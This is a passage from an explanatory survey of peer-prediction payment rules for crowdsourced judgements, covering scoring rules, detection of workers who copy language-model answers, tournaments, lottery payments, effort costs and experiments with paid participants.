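where P is the probability of sunshine before anyone looks. If P is 50 per cent, forecasts of 90 and 70 per cent earn 0.28 each, while forecasts of 90 and 30 per cent cost each worker 0.39. Workers who choose a category earn a similar payment for how much their answer helps to predict another worker's category. The requester then rescales that payment, using a multiplier and a constant that depend on the category.

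A graph of a worker's expected payment against their belief that it will be sunny shows how she finds these numbers. For honest forecasters, the graph is a curve that bends upwards. For anyone who answers "likely sunny", it is a straight line. The line must not rise above the curve anywhere, or forecasters with those beliefs would switch to "likely sunny". It must also not fall below the curve at the belief of a worker whose honest answer is "likely sunny", or that worker would switch to stating a probability. Only the line that just touches the curve at that worker's belief meets both conditions, and this fixes both numbers.

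Their other mechanism, based on mutual information, compares each worker with one worker from every group. For each comparison, she earns the amount by which her answer improves a forecast of the other worker's answer, as measured by a strictly proper scoring rule. Because she faces the same comparisons whichever form she chooses, she can't gain by replacing her honest answer with a less informative one. The requester computes the forecasts, so workers don't have to predict anyone else's answers.

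Under both mechanisms, if the others are honest, a worker strictly loses by giving an answer that implies a probability of sunshine different from the one she believes, but she loses nothing by stating the same probability in another form. If "likely sunny" means 70 per cent, a worker who believes the probability is 70 per cent can give either answer, so the form she chooses does not always reveal which group she belongs to.

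Kong's result about unequal sets of answers does not apply here, because the requester knows how each group's signals are distributed. But Han and colleagues leave out the cost of effort, so they do not show that a worker would choose to become an expert.

If a requester paid essay graders this way, those who relied on writing signals would earn more because they share errors. Suppose she knew that these signals match an essay's quality 74 per cent of the time and assumed that graders' errors were independent. She would expect two such graders to agree on 62 per cent of essays, but they agree on 82 per cent. Their logarithmic payment, before rescaling, would average 0.123 instead of the 0.027 she expected. Two graders who judged quality would earn only 0.013 each.

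Han and colleagues tested the value of offering several forms of answer, but did not test the payments. In simulations of three settings, combined forecasts were most accurate when workers could answer in their own form. When the prior probability of sunshine was 80 per cent, making everyone state a probability gave poor forecasts even with large crowds. The simulated non-experts picked a number at random from the range that their category suggested and ignored the high prior.

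They also polled 707 Mechanical Turk workers in the two days before the 2020 US presidential election. Each worker predicted the winner, chose one of four ranges for Donald Trump's electoral votes, and gave an exact number. The workers were then asked which question best matched what they knew, and 33 per cent chose the winner question, 42 per cent the ranges and 25 per cent the exact number. Trump received 232 votes, and the workers who chose the exact-number question came closest on average. Their choice of question therefore revealed something about their knowledge, but everyone received the same 30 cents, so they had no financial reason to overstate or understate what they knew.

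## When workers copy a language model's answer

Pasting a task into a chatbot takes seconds, and workers who use similar language models will often get the same answer without communicating. They therefore don't need to agree on a secret letter code, which would be hard for strangers on a large platform. A model's answer is a cheap signal in the exact sense of the earlier theorems, because it takes almost no effort to get and is correlated across workers. Unlike an essay's length in the running example, it usually also contains some information about what the requester wants to know.

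Suppose a model favours one answer for each essay, gives that answer in nine replies out of ten, and the favoured answer is right 70 per cent of the time. Nora and Paul are right 80 per cent of the time when they read carefully. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, they score 0.18 each if both work honestly and 0.32 each if both copy the model. If only Nora copies, she scores 0.10, because the model's answers partly agree with Paul's honest ones.

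Real answers show the same kind of correlation. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked survey participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people they suspected of using a model, 16 chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153. On a question about how drone operators should handle personal data, the suspected model users' answers were also closer in meaning to one another, with an average computed similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.35 among everyone else's.

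### How often workers use models

How often workers use a language model depends heavily on where the requester recruits them. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and flagged 8 per cent of 50 participants on Prolific and 84 per cent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. They flagged people who admitted using a model or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They could not confirm any case, or tell whether a model had written the answer or only corrected its grammar. The Mechanical Turk figure may also partly reflect organised fraud, since 41 per cent of those participants had closely related internet addresses. Xu and Malkin cite a 2023 estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used models to summarise text.

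Nearly a third of about 800 Prolific participants told researchers they had used language models in some of their survey work, according to Stanford's business school. This is consistent with the lower figure of 8 per cent, because it covers everything a person has done on the platform, while the 8 per cent covers one short survey.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a more reassuring study, in which fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies appeared to come from a chatbot. About 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk did. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which outside researchers cannot test. The study also looked for software that completes whole surveys, so it provides little evidence about people who paste in a model's answers.

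Requesters who suspect copying often rely on weak evidence. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds, and 44 said they had seen model-generated ones. Among those 44 researchers, 64 per cent named unusually fast work as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected model users typically took longer than other participants, although the difference was not statistically significant.

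All these figures concern written answers or whole surveys. A worker who copies a model's choice by clicking "A is better" leaves no text to inspect, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often this happens. The closest evidence is anecdotal. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors who help improve OpenAI's models, some by rating ChatGPT's responses. One said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and regularly lost their jobs for it.

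### Sorting tasks by the model's answer

A requester cannot condition on a secret code she has never heard of, but she can ask a language model the same questions as her workers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, built a scoring rule on this idea. It applies correlated agreement, which rewards matches beyond chance, separately to each group of tasks that got the same answer from the model. To score Nora:

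1. The requester gets a model's answer to each task, or to a sample of them, and sorts the tasks into piles by that answer.
2. She scores Nora by correlated agreement within each pile, taking both the bonus task and the penalty task from that pile. She also works out separately for each pile which answers count as agreeing.
3. She averages the results within each pile and adds up the averages, weighting each by the pile's share of all tasks.

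Expected scores equal half the total-variation version of conditional mutual information, the measure used in payment by level. Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanisms require workers to report the low-effort signal, but under this rule the requester supplies it herself.

The example gives these scores when the requester sorts by one fresh reply from the model:

| Nora and Paul | Without sorting | With sorting |
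|---|---|---|
| Both grade honestly | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Both copy the model | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| One copies, the other is honest | 0.10 | 0.03 |

With sorting, honest work now scores best, though copiers still score above zero because the model sometimes gives the requester a different reply from the one it gave them. Without sorting, Nora would score more by copying than by working honestly once about 27 per cent of her possible partners copied, even before counting the effort saved. Sorting raises that threshold to about 61 per cent.

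### What the model's answer has to explain

Zhang and colleagues first prove a guarantee against every kind of dishonesty, including strategies that combine a worker's own judgement with a model's. It needs two strong assumptions:

- Once the requester knows her model's answer, the answer a worker got from a model reveals almost nothing more about the truth.
- Once she knows both the truth and her model's answer, the answers that two workers got from models are almost independent of each other.

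If both conditions hold exactly, no strategy earns more than honest work, even if cheaters distort the requester's estimate of which answers agree. If they hold only approximately, the guarantee weakens quickly. On a two-answer task, if each probability were off by 0.01, the theorem would still allow dishonest workers to earn up to 0.28 more than honest ones, which is more than honest graders earn in total in the example.

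The second assumption matters because workers can profit from blending the two signals. The proof constructs a case like the following one, which shows what Nora, Paul and their models think of the essays in a single pile:

| Share of essays | Nora | Nora's model | Paul | Paul's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| 30% | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| 30% | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
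| 10% | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| 10% | Good | Good | Good | Good |

If both workers report their own judgement, they match on 90 per cent of essays and would match on 62 per cent by chance, so they score the difference, 0.28. If each instead writes "bad" only when they and their model both think so, they always match and would match on 68 per cent by chance, so they score 0.32. But the requester loses Paul's judgement on the 10 per cent of essays where he alone saw a problem.

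This case conflicts with another of Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, that a worker's judgement and her language model's answer are related only through the truth, because Nora never dislikes an essay that her model likes, whatever its real quality. The same danger arises in a simpler case that satisfies the assumption. Suppose that 10 per cent of the comments in a pile are toxic and that careful workers always recognise them. Both workers' models flag the same 8 per cent of the comments, regardless of whether they are toxic. Honest workers score 0.18 and copiers 0.15, but workers who flag a comment whenever either they or the model would flag it score 0.28.

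Blending requires a worker to do the work first, so it won't appeal to someone who wants to avoid effort. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider what they call naive strategies, in which a worker answers some tasks honestly and copies or guesses on the rest. A weaker condition is enough for honesty to outscore these strategies. Within the piles, two honest workers' answers must share more information than two copied answers do, and more than a copied answer shares with an honest one. Nora and Paul's scores in the table meet this condition, since 0.16 exceeds both 0.12 and 0.03.

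The condition would fail if honest workers were right only 70 per cent of the time, like the students in the running example, because honest work would then score 0.07 and copying 0.12. The requester could restore the condition by asking the model three times and sorting the tasks by its majority answer, which would reduce the copiers' score to about 0.03. Zhang and colleagues sorted by only one reply per task.

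### Tests on comments and chatbot answers

Zhang and colleagues checked the assumptions on two existing datasets. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, people recruited on Prolific had made 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers, rating on a five-point scale which they preferred. The researchers had five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Phi and Mistral) answer every question three times.

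The strong assumptions failed because, even after the requester sorted by one reply from a model, two further replies from the same model had more in common than random answers would. The weaker condition held in nearly every comparison when the requester sorted by the model that the cheater had used. When she sorted by a different model, copied answers often kept much of their correlation with human answers.

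The exception was GPT-4 on the chatbot comparisons. After sorting, two GPT-4 replies shared more by the total-variation measure than two human workers did (0.256 versus 0.225), so a crowd in which everyone copied GPT-4 would outscore an honest one.

The researchers then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20 per cent copied a model on every task, up to 20 per cent answered at random, and up to 20 per cent mostly gave the commonest answer. The test was how well each scoring method separated the cheaters from the original workers. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the averages for the chatbot comparisons:

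| Model the cheaters copied | Correlated agreement | Error-rate estimation | Correlated agreement with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Error-rate estimation is a standard statistical method that estimates the true answers and each worker's error rates together. It does not use the model's answers, yet it did at least as well as sorting against cheaters who copied any of the four weaker models. Those models' answers differed enough from human ones for the copiers to stand out.

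Workers who copied GPT-4 did not stand out. Before sorting, GPT-4's answers shared more information with a human expert's answers than two experts' answers shared with each other. Sorting therefore helped most against GPT-4, the strongest model, even though the weaker condition failed for it. This is probably because at most a fifth of the crowd copied GPT-4, so the method compared copiers mainly with honest workers.

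On the comments, sorting raised the AUC over ordinary correlated agreement by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the copiers used GPT-4. When they used the other models, it raised the AUC by 0.06 to 0.18 in eleven of twelve comparisons. Sorting usually beat ordinary correlated agreement even when the requester had the model's answers to only half of the tasks.

Requesters rarely know which model their workers use. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each worker once for every likely model and keeping the lowest score. An honest worker should score reasonably well for every model, while a copier should score badly for the model they copied. This method gave the most consistent results when simulated cheaters chose at random between two models.

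They also tried a version for written work, using reviews of 500 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 numbers that recorded praise or criticism of qualities such as novelty and clarity. The requester removed whatever a review had in common with a model-written one before comparing reviewers. This detected cheaters better than comparing the reviews directly, but the theorems do not cover this version.

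No worker in these tests knew about the scoring rule or was paid based on it. The simulated copiers were also easy to detect because they used a model on every task and never edited its answers. A worker who copied only on the harder half of the tasks would be more difficult to detect. The original workers were treated as honest, although some had probably been careless, which would make every method look worse than it is.

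### When people are still the standard

The method assumes that the requester wants human judgement and that the model falls short of it. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people, whatever human answers have in common that the model's answers lack may no longer reflect the truth. The five models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger, so models are already much better than people on many factual tasks.

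Suppose the model is always right on the quiz that asks which state is closest to each of many places. An expert also writes "Maine" for every question the model answered with "Maine". Her answers don't vary within that group, so she scores zero. Workers who write "Florida" on the Africa question and "Maine" on the others agree with each other beyond what the model's answer explains, so they earn a positive score for a shared mistake. A requester whose model is always right should use its answers instead.

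The assumption still holds when the requester wants to know what people themselves think or have experienced. A model may predict very well whether a diner enjoyed her meal, but it has no experience of the meal to report. Velutharambath and colleagues similarly consider model use a threat to studies that try to capture authentic human judgement, and less of a concern for factual or retrieval tasks. The assumption also holds for expert work where experts still know things that models do not, but a requester has to check this for each kind of task and again when new models appear.

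Better models make it harder to score even opinions. If a model can predict which of two chatbot answers most people will prefer, then among tasks where it makes the same prediction, workers' choices may reflect only individual taste. Two honest workers will then agree no more often than chance, and both will score about zero. The score measures what workers share beyond the model's prediction, so it cannot distinguish an honest worker with unusual preferences from one who is guessing.

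### Planting wrong suggestions

Some requesters show workers a model's answer and pay them to correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people reviewing such suggestions on subjective labelling tasks often accept them, which moves the labels towards the model's. It also found that they work no faster than people without suggestions.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show why it is hard to pay for careful review when the model is nearly always right. Suppose the model is wrong on 1 per cent of tasks, and catching a share e of those mistakes takes a worker effort worth e²/2 on every task. If the requester pays for each correct final answer, extra effort affects the worker's pay on only one task in a hundred. To get her to catch half of the mistakes, the requester would have to pay 50 per correct answer for effort worth 0.125. Yin and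 colleagues prove that, as the model becomes more accurate, the required payment grows without limit under any rule based only on accuracy. They count ordinary checks of agreement between workers among such rules.

Sorting by the model's answer does not solve this problem. If the model were consistently right on 99 per cent of essays, honest graders would earn almost nothing within each pile, just as the image screeners did when 99 per cent of images were clean.

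Their solution is to plant mistakes. On a small share of tasks, the requester knowingly shows the worker a wrong suggestion and pays a bonus if the worker corrects it. With planted mistakes on 5 per cent of tasks and a bonus of 10, the same worker does best by catching half of all mistakes, which costs the requester an average of 0.25 per task. This cost does not depend on the model's accuracy.

As with golden questions, the requester needs tasks with known answers, and workers must not be able to recognise these tasks. A worker who ignores the suggestion and asks her own chatbot may also find the planted mistake without doing any work. The requester can make this harder by planting real mistakes that models have made and people have corrected. However, she needs a supply of them, and a newer model may no longer make them.

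## How large and how risky the payments must be

A payment rule can give careful work the highest average score and still be impractical. If careful and careless work score nearly the same, the requester must pay a large amount per point to make careful work worth the effort, which also makes workers' pay vary more by chance.

The essay example shows how large the effect can be. Under Multi-HMIM, the few-task version of payment by level, a student scores 0.062 on average for reporting her quality signal and 0.035 for entering her writing signal as quality. Judging quality takes a low-cost student 3 more units of effort. Kong and Schoenebeck do not work out what this implies for pay, but it follows from the example's probabilities. The requester must multiply the scores by 3/0.027, or about 111. That is a weight of about 56, since the rule doubles the weight. If the bonus and the penalty come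 from different essays, each comparison has these results:

| What the student enters as quality | Gains 111 | Gets nothing | Loses 111 | Average pay | Average after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her quality signal | 28% | 50% | 22% | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Her writing signal | 26% | 51% | 23% | 3.8 | 1.8 |

So a student who spends 5 units of effort faces a swing of 111 either way. After twenty independent comparisons, a careful student still has about a one in three chance of owing the requester money. The requester could average many comparisons instead of paying for each one in full, but she would need about 130 to shrink the typical deviation to the size of the average payment.

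Few workers would accept a job that might leave them in debt. Limited liability requires that no payment be negative. The requester can meet this requirement by adding 111 to every payment, but a careful student then receives about 118 on average for 5 units of effort, and a student who does nothing receives 111. Waiving the losses instead would remove the incentive to grade carefully. A student who tossed a coin would win 111 a quarter of the time, averaging 27.8 for no effort, while a careful grader would average 31.0, or 26.0 after subtracting the 5 units of effort.

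Dislike of risk can also keep a student from taking part, even when the average payment is positive. If she minds losing 111 twice as much as she enjoys winning it, each comparison is worth about −17 to her before counting her effort.

### Paying by rank

*High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) illustrates the same problem with a worker who chooses how hard to work. Full effort costs her $10 and earns an average score of 10. Ninety per cent effort costs $9 and earns an average of 9.9, and bad luck can bring either score down to zero. The last dollar of effort adds only 0.1 points, so the requester must pay $10 per point to make it worthwhile, or $100 on average for $10 of effort. The requester could instead subtract 9 points from every score and pay only $10 on average, but a worker who scored zero would then owe $90.

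Their solution is a tournament that ranks the workers by score and pays a fixed prize for each rank. No prize is negative, and the requester knows the total bill in advance. A small improvement in a worker's score can move her past several others, so the requester doesn't need to pay for the large part of the score that everyone earns anyway.

If workers care only about their average payment, the cheapest tournament usually gives everything to the winner. The exception is when that prize would not cover the workers' effort. In Zhang and Schoenebeck's example, an $80 prize leads ten workers to spend $10 of effort each. Each worker receives $8 on average, so she would do better not to take part. A larger prize for the winner alone would lead the workers to work harder than the requester wanted. The requester can instead raise the total to $100 and split it equally among several top workers,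 choosing their number so that $10 remains each worker's best level of effort.

Workers who dislike losses need different prizes. The lowest-ranked workers get nothing, those in the middle get exactly enough to compensate for their effort, and the winner gets more. For workers who dislike risk more generally, the best prizes fall gradually with rank until they reach zero.

These results assume that workers are identical and that their scores follow a bell curve. But two of the essay graders need half as much effort as the others to judge quality.

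A tournament can also reward dishonesty. A worker who scrambles some of her reports may lower her average score but make her scores more variable, which helps when only first place pays. In a contest with 50 honest workers of equal ability, each wins 2 per cent of the time. Zhang and Schoenebeck prove that a worker whose scores varied enough could win nearly half the time, no matter how low her average was.

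To prevent this, they add random noise to everyone's score before ranking them. If the noise is large enough, a worker gains little from making her score more variable but still loses by lowering its average. The guarantee covers winner-take-all contests and requires a scoring rule under which any lie strictly lowers the average score.

The noise also hides some of the difference that effort makes. Zhang and Schoenebeck measure this difference by sensitivity:

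sensitivity = rise in average score per unit of extra effort / standard deviation of the score.

In their experiments, noise with five times the standard deviation of the original scores was enough in many cases. That much noise cuts sensitivity to about a fifth, so a winner-take-all prize must be about five times as large, unless the original prize was already too small to cover everyone's effort.

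Even so, tournaments were much cheaper than payments proportional to scores. Zhang and Schoenebeck simulated 52 workers and 1,000 tasks, using error rates estimated from real crowdsourcing data. For almost every target level of effort, the tournament with added noise needed a smaller budget, even though they set up the comparison to favor proportional payments. They tested a limited set of lies, so more inventive ones might still succeed.

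### Honesty for workers who do not care about averages

Requesters often prefer to pay a simple bonus to every worker whose score passes a cutoff, and students may care only about their letter grade. In these cases, a rule that gives honest workers the highest average score does not guarantee that honesty is best. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang and colleagues therefore look for rules that, like the ranking rule for conference papers, have stochastic dominance. This means that if the other workers are honest, lying never improves a worker's chance of reaching any given score. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one.

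Plain output agreement meets this standard when beliefs are self-dominating, but they found no existing multi-task scheme that meets it in general. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with just two essays, each essay serves once for the bonus and once for the penalty. If Nora and Paul are both honest and each right 80 per cent of the time, Nora averages 0.18 but has a 5 per cent chance of the lowest score, −1. If she writes "good" on both essays, her bonuses and penalties cancel and she always scores zero. A student who would fail the course with −1 but pass with zero should therefore write "good" on both.

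The peer truth serum of Faltings and colleagues creates the opposite temptation, because it pays for a match in inverse proportion to how common the answer is. Suppose 75 per cent of buyers like a typical product. A match on "liked" then pays 1.33 and a match on "disliked" pays 4. In the earlier example of product reviews, an honest reviewer earns 1.12 on average and one who always writes "disliked" earns 1. But the honest reviewer receives 4 only 8.5 per cent of the time, while the dishonest one receives it 25 per cent of the time. The dishonest reviewer would therefore do better if a bonus depended on getting 4.

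A lottery solves both problems. The requester rescales the score to run from 0 to 1 and uses it as the worker's chance of winning a fixed prize. Since the worker can only win or lose, she does best by maximising her chance of winning, and honesty does that because it maximises her average score.

This method, which Zhang and colleagues call direct rounding, does not make the payments smaller. For the essay graders, the prize would be about 222, and a student would win it 53 per cent of the time if she judges quality and 52 per cent if she judges only the writing. The method also loses the benefit of averaging over many tasks. For output agreement on 100 tasks, a single lottery based on the total score is a tenth as sensitive as the score itself.

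Splitting the tasks into separate groups and running a small lottery for each recovers part of the loss. With K groups, sensitivity is √K times what a single lottery gives. Even then, correlated agreement has at most half its original sensitivity, because it needs two tasks for every score.

For questions with two possible answers, they propose a better method, called enforced agreement:

1. The requester decides beforehand how many times each answer should appear in a worker's reports.
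2. If a worker gives one answer too often, the requester picks some of those reports at random and changes them to the other answer.
3. She then pays for plain agreement with a peer.

Suppose a reviewer likes three products and dislikes one, and the requester has set the numbers at three "liked" reports and one "disliked" report. A buyer who likes a product expects a peer to like it with probability 0.78, and one who dislikes it still puts that probability at 0.66. Under plain output agreement, an honest reviewer expects 3 × 0.78 + 0.34 = 2.68 matches, while one who claims to like everything expects 3.00. Under enforced agreement, the requester changes one of the latter's four "liked" reports to "disliked" at random. Three times out of four she picks a product the reviewer liked, so this reviewer expects only 2.50 matches, while an honest reviewer still expects 2.68.

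The proof generalises this example. Every lie replaces tasks that have a higher chance of a match with tasks that have a lower one, so lying can only reduce the chance of reaching any given total. The proof holds for any numbers the requester chooses, as long as workers' answers are positively related. But with more than two possible answers, some ways of swapping labels can do better than honesty at certain score levels.

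Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 workers who judged whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. Combining enforced agreement with a bonus for scores above the 75th percentile required a smaller budget than any other combination they tried, including the best scheme that paid in proportion to scores. The saving grew with the level of effort they wanted from workers. Chen and colleagues report a similar advantage for their ranking rule, which was the most sensitive rule they tested once workers ranked enough items.

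However, none of these methods deals with signals that take little effort to observe, such as an essay's length. If half the essays are long and the requester expects half the grades to be "good", students who all grade by length always match each other's grades and never trigger a correction.

### How closely pay follows quality

Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) argue in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* that a payment should reflect the work a person did. They give the example of a student who has an 80 per cent chance of an A and a 20 per cent chance of an F. She might have the same average as a student with a B, but she would not think the arrangement fair. Measurement integrity is the degree to which payments reflect the work done, and one way to measure it is the correlation between workers' scores and the quality of their reports.

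In simulated courses, 500 students each graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. Students differed in effort and in how generously they graded, but all reported honestly. The simplest rule in the comparison paid students more the closer their grades were to the average of the four grades for each submission. Over a semester of many assignments, its payments matched students' accuracy almost perfectly.

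Most peer-prediction rules did much worse, and many did worse than output agreement. DMI gave everyone zero until the researchers changed the set-up, because it needs 22 tasks when there are eleven possible grades, and these students graded four submissions at a time. Grades from four semesters of a real algorithms course gave noisier results, but the same five rules came out ahead.

The accurate rules were also the easiest to exploit. A student paid for closeness to the average could improve her rank by moving each grade halfway towards the grade she expected beforehand. Burrell and Schoenebeck got the best compromise by first estimating each grader's bias and reliability, and then using those estimates to pay for shared information. In their simulations, one such rule gave students almost nothing to gain from any of the lies tested. They left the problem of signals that take little effort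 to obtain for later work.

A requester cannot judge from a correlation or a sensitivity whether a rule is good enough. Xu and colleagues convert both into spot-check equivalence, the share of tasks that a requester who had the correct answers would need to check to do as well as the peer-prediction rule. A value of 0 means the rule is no better than paying at random, and 1 means it is as good as checking every task.

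They connect the two yardsticks through a contest between two workers for a single prize. Each worker bears a cost equal to the square of her effort, and the quality of her reports varies around her effort with a standard deviation of 1. To get an effort of 1 from both workers, the requester needs a prize of 7.1 if she measures quality perfectly, and 14.2 if her scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with quality. In this example, sensitivity equals the correlation. Xu and colleagues prove that with many workers and bell-curve scores, a rule with higher sensitivity also has higher measurement integrity, so both give the same spot-check equivalence.

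In the main simulation, 50 workers each labelled 50 of 500 tasks with one of four answers. When workers put in 60 per cent of full effort, output agreement and the peer truth serum did better than checking 60 per cent of tasks. Correlated agreement and two mutual-information rules did slightly worse than checking half the tasks. At low effort all five did poorly, because each worker's score depended on peers whose reports were mostly noise. Giving workers more tasks considerably helped the mutual-information rules, which have to estimate how reports are related, but made no difference to output agreement.

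These results don't show that output agreement is the best choice. The simulated workers always reported what they saw, so the results leave out the expert who writes "Florida". The workers also had no shared signal that they could observe with little effort. Xu and colleagues put the equivalence of peer prediction at zero in Gao and colleagues' setting, where everyone who makes no effort sees the same thing.

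The requester can estimate sensitivity from real reports without knowing any correct answers. She replaces some of a worker's reports with random ones, recalculates the score, and compares the average drop with the spread of scores across workers. This works only if low-effort answers resemble random ones, and grades from students who judge work by its length would not.

### Setting a bonus when effort costs differ

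So far the requester has known what effort costs. Liu and Chen (2016, *Learning to Incentivize*) let the cost vary from worker to worker and task to task, and study how large the bonus for agreement should be. In equilibrium, workers make an effort when it costs them less than a threshold and guess otherwise.

Suppose workers are right 80 per cent of the time with effort and 60 per cent without it, and effort costs at most 1. If everyone else works, effort raises a worker's chance of a match from 56 to 68 per cent. The bonus must therefore be 1/0.12, or about 8.3, to get effort from everyone, and the average payment is 5.7. In general, with accuracies h and l, the minimum is

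highest effort cost / [(2h − 1)(h − l)].

A requester may prefer to pay less and get effort from fewer workers. If three-quarters of workers have costs below 0.5, a bonus of 5 is enough to get effort from them, because each gains 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 by working. The average payment falls to 3.1. The better choice depends on how much the requester values the lost accuracy. Liu and Chen show how to calculate the best bonus for several common distributions of costs.

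They also show that, with enough workers per task, comparing each worker with the majority of the others costs less than comparing her with one peer. If the majority were almost always right, a bonus of about 5 would be enough to get effort from everyone in this example, at an average payment of 4. But the expert would be less likely to earn the bonus. The person who knows that the answer is Maine has a 10 per cent chance of matching a random peer and almost no chance of matching the majority.

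Workers' beliefs about each other matter as much as the bonus. With a bonus of 8.3, effort is worth 1.00 to a worker who thinks everyone else is working, but only 0.33 to one who thinks they are all guessing. A requester could therefore get more effort from the same bonus by announcing that her workers are accurate, though they would have little reason to believe her if she announced it every time.

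When the requester doesn't know the distribution of costs, she can learn it over a series of tasks. In Liu and Chen's first method, she asks workers what effort costs them and gives them a reason to answer truthfully. Workers can still earn more by colluding on uninformative answers, and Liu and Chen expect this collusion to be harder to rule out when the same workers keep returning. In their later method, from *Sequential Peer Prediction*, the requester only posts a price for each round and collects answers. They prove a limit on the method's regret, the amount she loses by learning the right price instead of knowing it from the start.

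Penalties can help a requester choose whom to employ. In *Dwelling on the Negative*, Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues design a scheme that pays workers for agreeing with a partner and charges them for disagreeing, so that only workers above a chosen level of accuracy take part and make an effort. Suppose a match pays 1 and a mismatch costs 1.5. If partners are right 80 per cent of the time, an equally accurate worker gains 0.20 on average, before accounting for effort, while a worker who is right 55 per cent of the time loses about 0.18 and so does not take part. A requester who is not allowed to charge workers cannot screen them this way.

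Chen and Golab (2026), in *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, study how to balance rewards against penalties. Workers who vote with the majority share a reward, and those who vote against it share a penalty. The requester can adjust the ratio of reward to penalty. Raising it makes careful work more attractive relative to staying away, but not always relative to shirking.

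In one of their cases, six of eleven workers examine the task and are right 55 per cent of the time. The other five all give the same fixed answer, which is right half the time. That answer needs only one more vote to win, and it wins about 98 per cent of the time. Shirkers therefore collect the reward more often than careful workers, so a larger reward favours shirking, while a smaller one does not make up for the careful workers' effort. No ratio satisfies both conditions. In another case, four of ten workers shirk and the careful ones are right 90 per cent of the time. The starting ratio fails there, but a different one works. Chen and Golab compare careful, honest work only with this one kind of shirking, so even under a ratio that passes their test, workers may do better by copying some other shared cue.

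## Experiments with paid workers and students

The theory assumes that workers understand a payment rule and choose whatever pays best under it, but experiments give this assumption mixed support. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding truthful answers and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. Some experiments found large improvements, but in one the payments seem to have taught people to lie.

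### A candy game with fixed partners

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, recruited Mechanical Turk workers for a game about children collecting sweets at Halloween:

1. The computer picks one of two houses at random. M&M's make up 20 per cent of the sweets at one house and 70 per cent at the other, and the rest are gummy bears.
2. Each player privately receives one sweet from that house.
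3. She tells a clown which kind she received, and she may lie.
4. The clown pays her according to her claim and the other players' claims.

Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds with the same partners. Players could not talk, but they saw a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. Each player earned a dollar plus her average payment per round. The researchers tested four payment rules in about a hundred games each, and honesty was an equilibrium under all of them.

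| Payment rule | Pay per round if all are honest | Pay if all name the same sweet | Most common uninformative outcome | Games that ended with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, with more for "M&M's" | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | All "M&M's", 46% of games | About 5% |
| Agreement, with equal pay for both | $0.98 | $1.50 | All "gummy bears", 36% | Under 4% |
| Best pay for matching exactly two of three others | $0.90 | $0.80 | Random claims, 11% | None |
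| The same, with very low pay for unanimity | $0.50 | $0.15 | All "M&M's", under 2% | None |

Under the first two rules, many groups settled on a single answer. When both sweets paid the same, they usually chose gummy bears, which made up 55 per cent of sweets overall. Some players said they had noticed this and coordinated on it. The last two rules kept most groups from settling on one answer but did not make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random, perhaps because they could not work out what to do.

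Another 411 people played for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than lying. But the people on flat pay also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the payment rule.

The game measured only honesty, because players received their signals without doing any work. It also did not test payments that subtract chance agreement, under which a group that always said "M&M's" would have earned nothing.

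### Claims to recognise things that do not exist

The Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predict, has had more encouraging results. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which brands, names and scientific terms they recognised, and how many others would recognise them. A third of the items were invented, so the researchers could count false claims.

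They told one group that a "Truth Score", invented by an MIT professor, rewarded honest answers, but they did not explain the formula. They asked a comparison group to be honest and paid them without regard to the truth of their answers. Half of the participants also earned 10 or 25 cents for each item they said they recognised, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The table shows how often people claimed to recognise invented items:

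| Participants | No truth serum | No truth serum, paid to exaggerate | Truth serum | Truth serum, paid to exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 people in university laboratories | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| 117 students online | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

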